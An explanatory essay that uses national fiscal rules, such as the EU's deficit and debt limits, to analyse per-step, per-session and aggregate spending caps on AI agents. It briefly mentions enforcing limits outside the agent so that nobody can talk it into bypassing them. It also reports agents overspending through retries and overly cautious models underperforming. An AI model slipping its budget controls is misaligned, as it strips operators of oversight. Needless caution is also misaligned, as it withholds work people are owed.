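# What national fiscal rules teach about per-period limits on autonomous AI agents

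## Yearly limits on governments and step limits on agents

A fiscal rule is a lasting numerical limit on a government's deficit, spending, revenue or debt. Governments adopt these rules mainly to hold down their total debt, but most of the limits apply to each year separately because finance ministries draw up budgets one year at a time.

People who deploy AI agents face a similar task. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code, calling outside services or messaging other agents. The operator, meaning the person or organisation that deploys the agent and sets its limits, may want an aggregate cap, which is a limit on the total money or computing the agent may use over the whole life of a task, deployment or budget. In practice the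 operator often relies on per-period limits, each of which fixes the most the agent may use in one step, task, day or year.

Economists have decades of evidence on how per-period limits work in governments. The record for agents is short, so applying that evidence to them is an inference. How far the inference holds depends on how governments and agents differ.

### Deficits, debt and the four kinds of rule

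A deficit is the amount by which a government's spending exceeds its revenue in one year. It is a flow, meaning an amount per period, while debt, the total the government owes, is a stock, meaning an amount that has built up. A government that owes 500 billion and runs a deficit of 30 billion ends the year owing about 530 billion. If it then runs a surplus of 10 billion, the debt falls to about 520 billion. These totals are approximate because exchange rates and interest rates also affect public debt, as *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) points out, and no government fully controls those rates.

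Their paper, written for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), divides fiscal rules into four kinds. A debt rule sets a ceiling or target for public debt, usually as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Such a rule is easy to explain to voters but gives a minister almost no help in drafting next year's budget. A budget balance rule limits the deficit, which is the main influence on debt and is largely under the government's control. Some versions limit the overall deficit, some exclude interest payments, and some remove the effects of boom and recession. The last of these is hard to explain and check.

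An expenditure rule caps the amount or growth rate of spending, often over three to five years. Officials find it simple to operate and monitor. But it sets no minimum for revenue, so it cannot guarantee any level of debt on its own. Revenue rules set minimums or maximums for what the state collects. Members of the West African Economic and Monetary Union use them to raise more tax, while Belgium uses them to keep the tax burden from growing too heavy. Most revenue rules have no direct link to debt.

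At the end of 2024, 122 economies had at least one numerical fiscal rule, more than twice as many as at the start of the century. They averaged 2.8 rules each. Debt rules and budget balance rules are the most common, with more than 100 countries using each. The most frequent combination pairs a debt rule with a budget balance rule, sometimes with an expenditure rule as well. The debt rule sets the debt anchor, the level of debt that the yearly limits are meant to secure, and the budget balance rule turns that anchor into a limit on each year's budget. This pairing is the closest thing in public finance to an aggregate cap with per-period limits underneath.

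The IMF counts a numerical target as a fiscal rule only if it binds for at least three years and the government may revise it only rarely, for example once per election cycle. Spending ceilings that a ministry can rewrite every year do not qualify. Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues dropped Nigeria from the latest edition of their *Fiscal Rules Dataset* (2025) because its deficit or spending targets changed so often. A rule can meet the IMF's test even if the government breaks it. The dataset records the rules that governments have on paper, and many governments exceed them.

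### What an agent uses up

An agent works in a loop. In each step it reads the situation, reasons about what to do and acts, and in the next step it also reads the result. In an example from the documentation for Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on Claude, a programmer asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a file. In the first step the agent runs the tests and finds three failures. In the second it reads the relevant code and the test file. In the third it edits the code and reruns the tests, which now pass. In the fourth it writes a short report. A large code restructuring job can take dozens of such actions.

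Limiting the number of steps an agent takes does not fix its cost. Each step uses tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and providers charge by the token. Late steps tend to cost more than early ones because the model rereads the accumulated history each time. *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, treats this cost as compounding and recommends a limit on how fast the history may grow. Storing the repeated text for reuse reduces the cost of rereading it but does not eliminate it.

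Most steps also include a tool call, which is a request to run a command or use an outside service. Tool calls can have their own fees, and the data they return adds to the token bill. Some spend money directly, and a few do things that can't be undone.

In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from its own customers, Anthropic found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Agents with at least one apparent safeguard made 80% of the calls, and 73% of the calls appeared to have a human involved in some way. These figures are rough because Claude did the classifying, the data cover only one provider, and Anthropic could not always tell a real action from a simulated one. A cap on consequential actions has to catch the small share of calls that are irreversible. A token budget will not catch them, because a disastrous email uses very few tokens.

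*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether agents can estimate the resources they will use, distinguishes between an agent's internal and external budgets. The internal budget covers the computation used by the agent's own reasoning, mainly tokens. The external budget covers the resources its actions commit, such as money, time and warehouse stock. A coding agent draws mostly on its internal budget, while a supply-chain agent commits money and storage space every time it places an order.

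Their notation for an internal budget is the arithmetic of deficits and debt in miniature. If *c*ₜ is the number of tokens used in step *t*, then use up to step *k* is

*C*ₖ = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₖ,

and a run of *T* steps has to satisfy *C*ₜₒₜₐₗ ≤ *B*, where *C*ₜₒₜₐₗ is the sum over all *T* steps and *B* is the aggregate cap. Each *c*ₜ is a flow and *C*ₖ is the stock. An external budget usually needs several such sums at once, each with its own cap. In the warehouse simulation that Lin and colleagues built, the agent has to watch dollars, weeks and "item-weeks" of storage together, and the three interact. Holding more goods raises revenue and eats up space. Drawing on credit helps the cash position now and brings repayments later, so an agent of this sort can run up debt in the ordinary sense of the word.

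Operators can easily confuse the two budgets because both are often stated in dollars. A $5 limit on model use doesn't limit how much an agent can spend with a company payment card.

### Where operators set limits today

The main products differ in what they count and over what span. Anthropic's Agent SDK caps a single run. LiteLLM, which passes an agent's requests to model providers and counts them, can cap each session, as its *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* covers limits for a whole organisation whose developers share one account with a model provider. For outside spending, AWS's *Create a payment session* explains how to give an agent a sum to spend before a deadline, and Stripe's *Issuing for agents* covers payment cards that agents can use to buy things on their own.

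| Span of the limit | Product | Limit in the provider's own example | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| One purchase | Stripe card | $100 | External |
| One run | Anthropic's Agent SDK | A maximum number of steps, a maximum spend on the model, or both | Internal |
| One session | LiteLLM | 25 model calls and $5 | Internal |
| One session | AWS payments | $100 within 60 minutes | External |
| One day | Anthropic's gateway | $100 for each contractor | Internal |
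| One month | Anthropic's gateway | $500 for each developer | Internal |
| One month | Stripe card | $1,000 | External |

Operators can combine limits that cover different periods. AWS recommends this because each catches a different fault. A limit per reasoning cycle catches a runaway loop, a limit per task catches a single request that has grown too large, and a limit per day catches use that stays high even when no single task looks odd. Some limits stop the agent, while others only trigger a warning.

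Aggregate caps are harder to find in the table, but Stripe offers one. Stripe's *The Card object* lists limits for a single authorisation, a day, a week, a month, a year and "all time", so an operator can cap lifetime spending as well as spending per period. Stripe can also cancel a card after a set number of payments, which makes it one of the few products here that cap actions as well as dollars. However, an operator has to choose these settings. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, a new card with no limits of its own gets a default limit of $500 a day, which permits $182,500 over a year.

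Other caps look like totals but can reset or apply to each user separately. LiteLLM's session counters expire after an hour by default, so a longer session can start again from zero. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, the dollar total accumulates across messages in a conversation, but a command that clears the conversation also restarts the budget. The "organisation" cap in Anthropic's gateway is an allowance that each developer inherits, so with 200 developers a cap of $500 a month permits $100,000 a month in total.

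### What separates a government from an agent

Debt limits usually scale with the economy. Suppose a country may owe up to 60% of GDP, and GDP grows from 1,000 billion to 1,050 billion. The ceiling rises from 600 billion to 630 billion, so a government already at the ceiling can borrow another 30 billion without breaking the rule, and it can borrow more each year as long as growth lasts. An agent's cap is usually a fixed sum, so any steady rate of spending eventually exhausts it. At $20 a day, a $1,000 cap runs out in 50 days. A government can also run a surplus and pay down debt, whereas an agent's total token spending can fall only through refunds. Findings about what deficit a country can sustain therefore need reworking before they apply to a fixed cap.

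Software can stop in the middle of a task. When a run in Anthropic's Agent SDK reaches its dollar cap, the run ends, the agent can't start any more subagents (agents that do part of its work), and any subagents still working in the background stop too. Governments can't stop spending this way, because pensions, salaries and interest fall due whether or not the deficit has reached its limit. How often governments exceed their deficit limits is therefore poor evidence of how often an agent will exceed a token budget that an outside program enforces.

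But stopping an agent also has drawbacks. If the programmer in Anthropic's example had allowed only two steps, the agent would have diagnosed the fault but stopped before repairing it. It would have used the tokens, and the tests would still be failing. Stopping also doesn't cancel commitments the agent has already made in the world. An agent looks rather more like a government when it draws on external budgets.

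Operators can also copy agents, which nobody can do with a country. Ten copies with a $5 cap each can spend $50 without any of them exceeding its limit. Anthropic warns that without limits per developer, one runaway fleet of agents could use up everything an organisation has committed to spend. Providers have partly addressed this. The Agent SDK counts subagents' spending toward the parent's cap, and Stripe lets an operator set one limit across all of a cardholder's cards. Both work only if the limit applies above the level at which operators copy agents. The nearest fiscal counterpart to a cap that misses copies is a national rule that covers the central government but not the regions.

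The last difference is who writes the rule. A national government legislates its own limit and can change it, and two-thirds of countries have revised their fiscal rules since the pandemic. In the 21 economies whose only rules come from a supranational body, such as a currency union, the government still chose to join that body. An agent normally has no say in its limits. AWS advises operators to enforce limits outside the agent's loop so that nobody can talk the agent into bypassing them.

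The IMF describes fiscal rules as a correction for distorted incentives and for pressure to overspend, particularly in good times. The government faces that pressure and can also relax the limit. With agents, the operator is in that position. Stripe tells operators that they can tighten a card's limits at any time, loosen them when they approve more budget, or remove them for agents they trust. Anthropic's *Spend Limits API* describes how an employee requests a higher limit and an administrator grants or refuses it, much as a spending department applies to a finance ministry. Few of these limits would count as rules under the IMF's three-year test.

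The operator can raise the cap, so it often resembles a government more than the agent does. Findings about why governments rewrite their limits or get around them therefore apply mainly to operators. Evidence from agents is a better guide to how an agent behaves under a limit it cannot change.

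## Deriving a per-period limit from a total

The European Union limits each member's government deficit to 3% of GDP in any year and its total government debt to 60% of GDP. A government that keeps to the yearly limit can still exceed the debt limit if its economy grows too slowly.

### What a 3% deficit does to debt

Suppose a government runs a deficit worth a share *d* of GDP every year while GDP grows at a rate *g*. Growth here is nominal, which means that it includes inflation. Each year growth shrinks the old debt relative to GDP and the new deficit adds to it, so the debt ratio *b* follows

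*b*ₜ = *b*ₜ₋₁ / (1 + *g*) + *d*.

The ratio settles where the two effects cancel, at *d*(1 + *g*)/*g*. When growth is low, this is close to *d*/*g*. By that approximation, a 3% deficit leads to a debt ratio of 60% when growth is 5% and 100% when growth is 3%. The exact formula gives slightly higher figures.

| Nominal growth | Where debt settles with a 3% deficit | Deficit that holds debt at 60% |
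|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63% | 2.9% |
| 4% | 78% | 2.3% |
| 3% | 103% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 153% | 1.2% |

Europe has moved down this table as its growth has slowed. Nominal growth in the eurozone was just over 5% in the 1990s, according to *Sustainable Fiscal Policy Calls for More Restrictive Debt Rules for Eurozone* (2017), a commentary from ifo, a German economic research institute. It was about 3% from 2000 to 2010 in the twelve older euro members, and ifo expected little more than 2% for the years to 2018. Buti and Gaspar (2021), in *Maastricht values*, put recent growth at around 3% and debt at about 100% of GDP in the twelve countries that negotiated the limits. The formula gives about the same debt level, but the match is partly luck, since these governments did not run a steady 3% deficit and two large crises intervened.

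A government can therefore obey the yearly limit every year and still miss the total. If it starts with debt at 60% of GDP and runs a 3% deficit while growth is 3%, its debt passes 61% after one year, 71% after ten and 79% after twenty. The drift is slow enough for a government to ignore for a long time. Reducing the debt is also slow. *How to calibrate fiscal rules* (Eyraud, Baum and colleagues, 2017), an IMF guide for finance ministries, gives the example of a country with 5% growth that wants to cut its debt from 70% of GDP to 60%. If it simply adopts the deficit that would hold debt at 60%, it needs about 15 years to get halfway.

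Once growth has fallen, the deficit and debt limits no longer fit together, and at least one has to change. The title of ifo's commentary calls for tighter rules. The ESM's *EU Fiscal Rules* (2021), a paper by staff of the eurozone's rescue fund, instead keeps the 3% deficit limit, on the ground that it has worked well as an anchor, and derives from it a new debt limit of 100%. The paper's practical argument is that 60% is now out of reach, since Portugal would need an average surplus of nearly 2.5% of GDP before interest payments to get there in 20 years. That may well be realistic, but it derives the total from the yearly limit rather than the yearly limit from the total, and a total that changes whenever the yearly limit fails to secure it does little to limit debt.

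### Where the two numbers came from

Nobody derived the 3% deficit limit from the 60% debt limit. The 3% dates from 1981, when a senior budget official in the French finance ministry asked two junior colleagues for a number that would help hold back ministers' spending requests. The two later told journalists that there was no economic reasoning behind it, according to Priewe's *Why 60 and 3 Percent?* (2020). Guy Abeille, a recent graduate of the French statistics school ENSAE, was present, according to the school's *The 3% and European public finance criteria*. French negotiators brought the number to the talks on the Maastricht Treaty, which led to the euro, and the Germans accepted it.

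Buti and Gaspar recall that the negotiators agreed on the 60% debt figure first, and that the twelve countries' debt had averaged almost exactly 60% of GDP over the five years to 1989. Belgium, Ireland and Italy had debts near or above 100% of GDP, so the treaty let a country exceed 60% as long as its debt was falling towards that level fast enough. The formula gives an idea of what "fast enough" could mean. At 5% growth, a country with debt of 100% of GDP and a deficit of 3% sees its debt ratio fall by about two points in the first year.

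Hans Tietmeyer, one of the German negotiators, recalled that people in the talks saw a "rough connection" between the two numbers at 5% growth, and admitted that this was not precise science. Buiter, in *Should We Worry About the Fiscal Numerology of Maastricht?*, calls both values arbitrary. Buti and Gaspar largely concede this but defend the numbers as clear focal points for public debate.

Priewe has a more damaging objection, which would hold even if growth had stayed at 5%. To keep its debt at 60%, a country would have to run an average deficit of 3%. In an ordinary recession tax revenue falls and the deficit might widen by three points, to 6%, which breaks the limit. To stay under 3% in a recession, the country has to roughly balance its budget in normal years, and then its debt drifts towards zero instead of 60%. The EU's 1997 Stability and Growth Pact took this approach, asking governments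 for budgets close to balance or in surplus. Buti and Gaspar think governments need that room to respect a hard ceiling in bad years, while Priewe doubts that zero debt is a sensible goal. None of them disputes that a number that works as an average is too tight as a ceiling whenever spending fluctuates.

### Leaving a buffer below the debt limit

Eyraud and colleagues recommend starting from the total. A finance ministry first estimates a maximum debt limit, above which debt is likely to grow out of control. The IMF's benchmarks for heightened risk were 70% of GDP for emerging economies and 85% for advanced ones. The ministry then simulates many possible paths for growth, interest rates and the exchange rate over about six years, along with the government's likely response to each. It looks for the highest starting level of debt from which no more than 10% of the paths cross the limit. That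 level is the debt anchor, and the gap between it and the limit is the buffer. If the limit were 85% of GDP and the worst tenth of paths added 20 points or more, the anchor would be about 65%.

The buffer has to be larger when the economy is more volatile, when the government reacts weakly to rising debt, or when the ministry will tolerate less risk. It also grows with the horizon. Eyraud and colleagues advise against looking further ahead than five or six years, because a simulation of bad luck repeated over 20 years would put the safe level of debt at zero.

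The weak point of the method is the maximum limit, which nobody can observe. Where it is especially uncertain, Eyraud and colleagues start from the largest surplus before interest that a government could plausibly sustain, around 4% of GDP in advanced economies and 2% in emerging ones. They then choose an anchor from which the government could stabilise its debt after bad shocks without exceeding that surplus. In *Fiscal Guardrails against High Debt and Looming Spending Pressures*, Acalin, Alonso and colleagues (2025) argue that one fixed limit for all countries is unsuitable because estimates of sustainable debt vary widely between countries and over time. In their version, the ministry forecasts the range of possible debt levels three years ahead, takes the 95th percentile, and sets the anchor so that even this bad outcome stays below the sustainable maximum. They would review the anchor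 every four or five years. Eyraud and colleagues acknowledge that their own methods address only protection against shocks and may be biased towards austerity in countries that need to borrow for investment.

Once the anchor is set, the yearly limit depends on how quickly the government wants to reach it. The country with 70% debt and 5% growth can run a deficit of 2.9% if it aims to approach 60% only in the very long run. To get there within 15 years, it has to hold the deficit to 2.4%. If it also expects pension and health costs to rise later, the limit must be even tighter in the early years to leave room for them. Similarly, if an agent's steps use more of its budget as its history lengthens, an even split allots too much to the early steps and too little to the late ones.

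### Why a step limit alone bounds nothing

The arithmetic is simpler for an agent's budget than for a government's, because there is no growing economy to account for. If *N* agents each take at most *K* steps, and each step costs at most *L*, the total cannot exceed *N* × *K* × *L*. Five agents with 40 steps each at $0.50 a step can spend at most $100. Without a limit on the number of steps, the total is unbounded, however small *L* is. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system from late 2025 in which two of four agents got stuck asking each other for clarification. The loop ran for eleven days and cost $47,000, and a limit on the cost of each step would not have ended it.

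*N* is just as easy to lose track of. If an agent may start three subagents and each of those may start three more, there are 13 agents in all, and a $20 allowance per agent becomes $260 in total. An operator who derives the step limit by dividing the aggregate cap by *N* × *K* relies on those two numbers as the Maastricht negotiators relied on 5% growth. But the operator can enforce *N* and *K*, which a finance ministry cannot do with growth.

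One of Ye and Tan's experiments suggests that limiting repetition can greatly reduce token use. They had pairs of agents write and review code for 70 programming problems. In one condition, the pairs had a budget of 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds of revision and regular updates on their usage. In the other, they had up to six rounds, no token limit and no updates. The limited pairs used 3,461 tokens on average, compared with 34,606 for the others. Their success rate was also lower, at 52.9% compared with 60.0%, but that difference could be chance in a sample of this size. Since the limited pairs used on average only 7% of their token budget, the reduction probably came mostly from the cap on rounds and the updates, though the design does not separate their effects.

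An operator can also limit the total without fixing *N*, by making each agent fund its subagents from its own budget. The subagents' budgets can add up to no more than the parent agent's, a rule Ye and Tan call a conservation law. The parent can split the money equally, in proportion to the expected difficulty of each part of the task, or according to what the subagents request, with a cap on requests. With $1,000 and a 10% reserve, three subagents would get $300 each under an equal split, or $400, $300 and $200 if the parent expects the difficulty of their parts to be in the ratio 4:3:2.

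Ye and Tan suggest a reserve of 10–15% as a rule of thumb, whereas the IMF would run a simulation to set the figure. In their test of the conservation law, three agents shared up to 100,000 tokens on each of 50 research topics, and the allotments never added up to more than the total. But one agent with an allotment of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it, because the number of tokens a model call uses is known only once the call has finished. The excess was 16% of the shared total, so the suggested reserve would not have covered it if the other two agents had used their full allotments. An operator with records of past runs could follow the IMF's approach and hold back enough to cover the overshoot in all but the worst few per cent of those runs.

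### Splitting $1,000 over 100 steps

Even with *N* and *K* fixed, a single per-step limit can be a poor fit. For example, suppose one agent has a $1,000 cap and a 100-step task in which 90 steps need $4 each and ten need $50 each. The task needs $860 in total, which is $140 under the cap.

An equal split allows $10 a step. The ninety cheap steps go through, but all ten costly ones fail, leaving $640 unspent and the task unfinished. To let the costly steps through, the operator has to raise the limit to $50, which permits $5,000 over 100 steps. No single step limit works, because any limit below $50 blocks the costly steps and any limit above $10 could let total spending exceed the cap. Priewe's objection that an average makes a bad ceiling applies to the $10 limit too.

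The operator could recompute the limit before each step as

(cap − spent) / (steps left).

The limit starts at $10 and rises whenever a step costs less than its share. It resembles the IMF's calculation of the deficit needed to reach a target by a given date, repeated every year. The total can never exceed the cap, because no step may spend more than an equal share of what remains.

How well the formula works depends on the order of the steps. If the ten costly steps come last, the agent has spent $360 before reaching them, the limit has climbed to $64, and all ten go through. If they come first, the limit is still between $10 and $11 and all ten fail, as they do under the fixed split. If every tenth step is costly, and a blocked step uses up its turn but no money, the first eight fail and the last two succeed. If every step so far has been cheap, the limit reaches $50 only after 87 steps.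 The formula shares out past savings but does not account for future needs, so it saves money for the end of the task whether or not the last steps need it.

A $50 step limit combined with a hard stop at $1,000 of total spending would allow the whole task to finish, with its steps in any order, because the task fits within both limits. For a task that needs more than $1,000, the hard stop would still protect the cap, but which steps got funded would depend on their order. If twenty steps needed $50 each and eighty needed $4 each, the task would need $1,320. With the costly steps first, the agent would spend the entire $1,000 on them and have nothing left for the other eighty.

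### Limits on average and limits in every run

Researchers often model an agent's choices as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and pays a cost, and chance helps determine the next state. Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is the standard treatment of the version with a budget. It usually asks for the highest expected reward subject to a limit on *expected* total cost:

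E[*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₜ] ≤ *B*.

An agent can keep its average cost within a $1,000 cap and still exceed the cap half the time, for example if half its runs cost $500 and half cost $1,500. An average limit also guarantees little about a single run. When costs can't be negative, an average of $1,000 implies only that no more than half of all runs cost $2,000 or more. An average limit may be good enough for an operator with thousands of similar, independent tasks and one budget for all of them, because the high and low runs roughly cancel. It is the wrong kind of limit for a single expensive task, or for actions where one excess does lasting harm. The IMF's calibration falls between an average limit and a strict cap, because it limits how *often* debt may exceed the ceiling and not just the average level of debt.

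To enforce a cap in every run, the agent's decisions have to depend on what it has left. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, therefore make the remaining budget part of the model. It starts at the full allowance of tool calls and output tokens, and each step's use comes off it:

remaining after the step = remaining before it − cost of the step.

Their agent answers questions by exploring several lines of inquiry, each scored for how promising it looks. It picks among them at random, with probability proportional to the score raised to the power 1/*r*, where *r* is the remaining share of the scarcer resource. The agent therefore favors the highest-scoring line more strongly as its budget runs down. If two lines score 0.8 and 0.4, it picks the better one 67% of the time with the whole budget left. With a quarter left, the power is four and it picks that line 94%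 of the time. On four sets of questions that require several searches to answer, this method with a small budget outperformed the usual approach of running many attempts in parallel with four times that budget. The comparison covers the whole method, including the scoring, so it does not show how much tying the power to the budget contributes by itself.

In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) scored any run that went over budget as zero, however good its answer. Even when agents were told after each tool call how much they had spent, strong models often went over budget by retrying failed calls. Models with more advanced reasoning kept to the budget better, but they were so cautious that they performed well below what they could have achieved.

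### What pacing gains and loses

The best theory of how to spread a budget over time comes from online advertising, where an advertiser with a fixed budget bids for one ad slot after another without knowing which slots will come up later. *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets* (Santiago Balseiro and Yonatan Gur, 2019) analyses a method called adaptive pacing. The advertiser divides the budget by the number of auctions to get a target spend per auction, and bids a fraction of what each slot is worth to it. It lowers the fraction after an auction that costs more than the target and raises it after one that costs less. With a target of $10, it may still pay $50 for a good slot. The method avoids the problem in the $1,000 example because it uses the equal split to guide average spending, not to cap each purchase.

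Balseiro and Gur measure the loss against the best bids the advertiser could have made in hindsight. If rivals' bids come independently from the same distribution, the average loss per auction shrinks towards zero as the number of auctions and the budget grow together. If rivals' bids can follow any pattern, pacing guarantees the advertiser only a fraction of the hindsight result, even in the long run, though no method can guarantee more.

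Suppose an advertiser can afford 50 of the next 100 ad slots. The first 50 are worth one point each, and the last 50 will turn out to be worth either three points each or nothing. If it buys 30 early slots and the late ones prove worthless, it gets 30 of a possible 50 points. If the late ones prove valuable, it buys 20 of them and gets 90 of a possible 150. Either way it gets 60% of the possible points, and buying more or fewer early slots would lower that share in one of the two cases. No formula for the limit can guarantee a larger share, because the advertiser has to choose how many early slots to buy before it knows what the late ones are worth.

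Ashwinkumar Badanidiyuru, Robert Kleinberg and Aleksandrs Slivkins reach a similar result in *Bandits with Knapsacks* (2013) for a harder problem, in which the buyer must learn by trial what each option yields and what it uses up. As budgets grow, the buyer's shortfall becomes small relative to what a buyer who knew the odds would earn with the best policy. The result again assumes that the odds stay fixed and that each trial is independent of the last.

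Agents rarely meet those assumptions. An advertiser that skips a slot loses only that slot, but a coding agent that skips an expensive test run may waste every step that follows. Liu and colleagues object that knapsack models add up the values of separate purchases, when the value of a tool call lies mostly in the later decisions it makes possible. Their method, INTENT, compares the remaining budget with the projected cost of the rest of the plan. Before a tool call, a second model simulates the remaining steps as if every call succeeded. INTENT then divides each call's price by its estimated chance of success, to allow for retries. Three $2 calls with success chances of 50%, 80% and 100% count as $4, $2.50 and $2, or $8.50 in total. The operator can scale this total up or down according to how much risk is acceptable, and INTENT blocks the proposed call if the result exceeds the remaining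 budget.

In the $1,000 example, a correct projection at the start would be $860, so a $50 first step would pass, as would every other step in any order. A projection above $1,000 would block the first step even though the task would have fit within the cap.

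## How well yearly limits have held down debt

Yearly limits seem to reduce governments' deficits, usually by a modest amount. They have been much less successful at keeping total debt below a set level, and governments that exceed a debt limit tend to stay above it for many years.

### How often governments exceed their limits

Alonso and colleagues estimated how many countries broke their own rules in the years before the pandemic.

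| Countries that broke the rule, 2009–2019 | Advanced economies | Emerging and developing economies |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit limit | about 20% | about 40% |
| Debt limit | about 60% | about 40% |

The figures for advanced economies suggest that a government can meet its yearly deficit limit and still break its limit on total debt. If 80% of these countries met the deficit limit and only 40% met the debt limit, then at least 40% met only the deficit limit, assuming that the same countries had both rules. The figures for emerging economies don't support this conclusion, because the same 40% of countries could have broken both limits.

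Part of the gap in advanced economies comes from old debt. Belgium and Italy were already far above the 60% limit when they accepted it, and a country that starts there can keep its deficit under 3% for decades without bringing its debt down to 60%. Very low interest rates also let rich countries carry more debt. The gap therefore doesn't prove that deficit limits failed to restrain borrowing. It does show that meeting the yearly limit is weak evidence about a government's total debt.

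The averages for 2004 to 2024 don't show the contrast in the table, because they pool rich and poor countries. Countries exceeded their deficit limits 47% of the time and their debt limits 44% of the time. These averages also include the pandemic. In 2020, more than 80% of countries with a budget balance rule ran deficits above the limit, many of them after suspending the rule. The share of countries above their debt limits rose more slowly, because some had left room below the limit.

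Debt above the limit is not always a legal breach. Some limits bind only from a future date. The Eastern Caribbean Currency Union, for example, has given its members until 2035 to bring debt down to 60% of GDP, so a member that owes 80% today may be complying. The EU treaty accepts debt above 60% if it is falling fast enough. Some countries also exclude certain public bodies or types of spending from the figure that the rule limits. Officials who apply the exact terms of a debt rule therefore find more compliance than a simple comparison of debt with the limit would suggest.

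### How long an excess lasts

Alonso and colleagues also estimated how much of one year's excess remains in the next, after allowing for economic growth. The share is 58% for governments above their deficit limit and 87% for those above their debt limit. At these rates, a typical excess deficit of 1.9% of GDP would shrink to 1.1% after one year, 0.6% after two and 0.2% after four. Half of an excess debt would remain after five years, and a quarter after ten.

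Actual recovery is often worse than this, because the estimates describe a return to the country's own average, not to the limit. Suppose a government's deficit averages one point over the limit, and a bad year pushes it to three points over. After one year it is still 2.2 points over. After five years it is 1.1 points over, so it has almost returned to its average without complying with the limit in any of those years.

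Deficits return to their limits more slowly in deep recessions. The estimates imply that about 48% of an excess deficit carries over into the next year in ordinary times and about 66% in a deep recession. The years since the pandemic fit this pattern. Five years on, about 40% of advanced economies and 60% of emerging and developing ones still had deficits above their limits, typically by 2.0 to 2.5% of GDP.

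In most of these countries, total debt seems to have had little influence on how closely the government kept to its yearly deficit limit, even when debt exceeded its own limit. For every ten points of GDP by which debt was over, the next year's deficit was only about 0.12 points lower relative to the deficit limit, and this effect is statistically weak.

### Thrifty governments and the selection problem

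Compliance rates don't account for what governments would have borrowed without any rule. A government could exceed its limit every year and still borrow less than it otherwise would have, while another could comply every year because it never wanted to borrow much.

Governments choose whether to adopt fiscal rules, so comparing those that have rules with those that don't may not show what the rules do. Economists call this a selection problem. Suppose thrifty voters like fiscal rules and elect governments that run deficits of 1% of GDP, while other voters see no need for rules and tolerate deficits of 4%. Countries with rules will then have deficits three percentage points lower even if the rules do nothing.

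The bias can also make fiscal rules look less effective than they are. Colombia and Brazil first adopted national rules after crises, to commit themselves to repairing their budgets. Comparing them with countries that had no crisis would make such rules look useless. Comparing them with their own crisis years would make the rules look better than they are, because deficits usually narrow after a crisis anyway.

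Selection also complicates the evidence on stronger rules. Alonso and colleagues found that in advanced economies, rules with better monitoring, enforcement and legal backing are associated with smaller excess deficits. The relationship was not statistically significant in emerging and developing economies. A government that already intends to obey its rule has less reason to object to strict enforcement, so that intention may explain both the stricter rules and the smaller deficits.

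*Do fiscal rules constrain fiscal policy?* (Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter, 2018) is a meta-regression, a statistical analysis of how the features of studies relate to their results. Taken together, the 30 studies it covers suggested that rules do restrain budgets, but those that dealt explicitly with the selection problem found weaker effects. There was also evidence of publication bias. In a 2016 version of the paper, Heinemann and colleagues reported that journals were more likely than working papers to contain significant, restraining effects. After correcting for either selection or publication bias, the overall result was no longer statistically significant at the usual threshold.

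The 30 studies can't rule out a zero effect at the usual confidence level, but that doesn't mean the effect is zero. Better evidence has to come from cases where something other than a government's own thrift determined whether it had a rule.

### Italian towns just above and below 5,000 people

In 1999 Italy's central government limited the growth of every municipality's "fiscal gap", roughly its deficit not counting transfers from the central government or payments on its debt. Towns that broke the limit faced a 5% cut in those transfers, a ban on hiring and smaller staff bonuses. From 2001 the government exempted towns with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants.

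A town of 4,900 people is much like a town of 5,100, so a comparison of the two should isolate the effect of the rule. Unfortunately the mayor's pay also jumps at 5,000 inhabitants, from about €2,170 to €2,790 a month, and better pay attracts more educated candidates. Grembi, Nannicini and Troiano (2016), in *Do Fiscal Rules Matter?*, got round this by using the years before the exemption, when the pay jump already existed but every town was under the rule. They calculated

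effect of the exemption = (small towns − larger towns, from 2001) − (small towns − larger towns, before 2001).

The second difference measures the effect of mayors' pay. Subtracting it leaves the effect of the exemption, as long as the effect of pay did not change. The sample covered 1,050 municipalities with 3,500 to 7,000 inhabitants between 1999 and 2004.

Exempt towns ran larger deficits. The difference was about €17 per person a year, a little under 2% of the municipal budget, when comparing only towns within 600 inhabitants of the threshold. It was about €9 when comparing those within about 1,500, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The fiscal gap, the measure the rule limited, grew by about 30%. Exempt towns used the freedom mainly to tax less. Their property tax rate was about 14% lower, and their spending did not clearly change.

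Grembi and colleagues estimate that about a third of the municipalities were still breaking the limit. The rule reduced deficits anyway, so a limit can have a real effect even when many municipalities break it.

The deficit rose only in towns whose mayor could run for re-election, and it rose more where more parties sat on the council. This fits the idea that the rule had restrained politicians who stood to gain from borrowing. The result may not apply far beyond its setting, because it concerns small towns under a limit that a higher government imposed and could punish them for breaking, and it covers only four years after the exemption. It also measures the effect of lifting a rule, which may differ from the effect of introducing one.

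### The Swiss debt brake

A country has only one national government, so economists compare its debt with that of a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other countries whose debt moved like the country's own before the fiscal rule. The rule's estimated effect is any gap that opens between the two afterwards.

Switzerland's debt brake, which ties federal spending to revenue adjusted for the business cycle, took effect in 2003. Salvi, Schaltegger and Schmid estimated in *Fiscal Rules Cause Lower Debt* (2020) that the brake lowered the public debt ratio by 2.5 percentage points on average up to 2010. They found no sign that the federal government did this by shifting debt to the cantons and municipalities or by cutting investment. This is among the few results about debt itself and not just the deficit.

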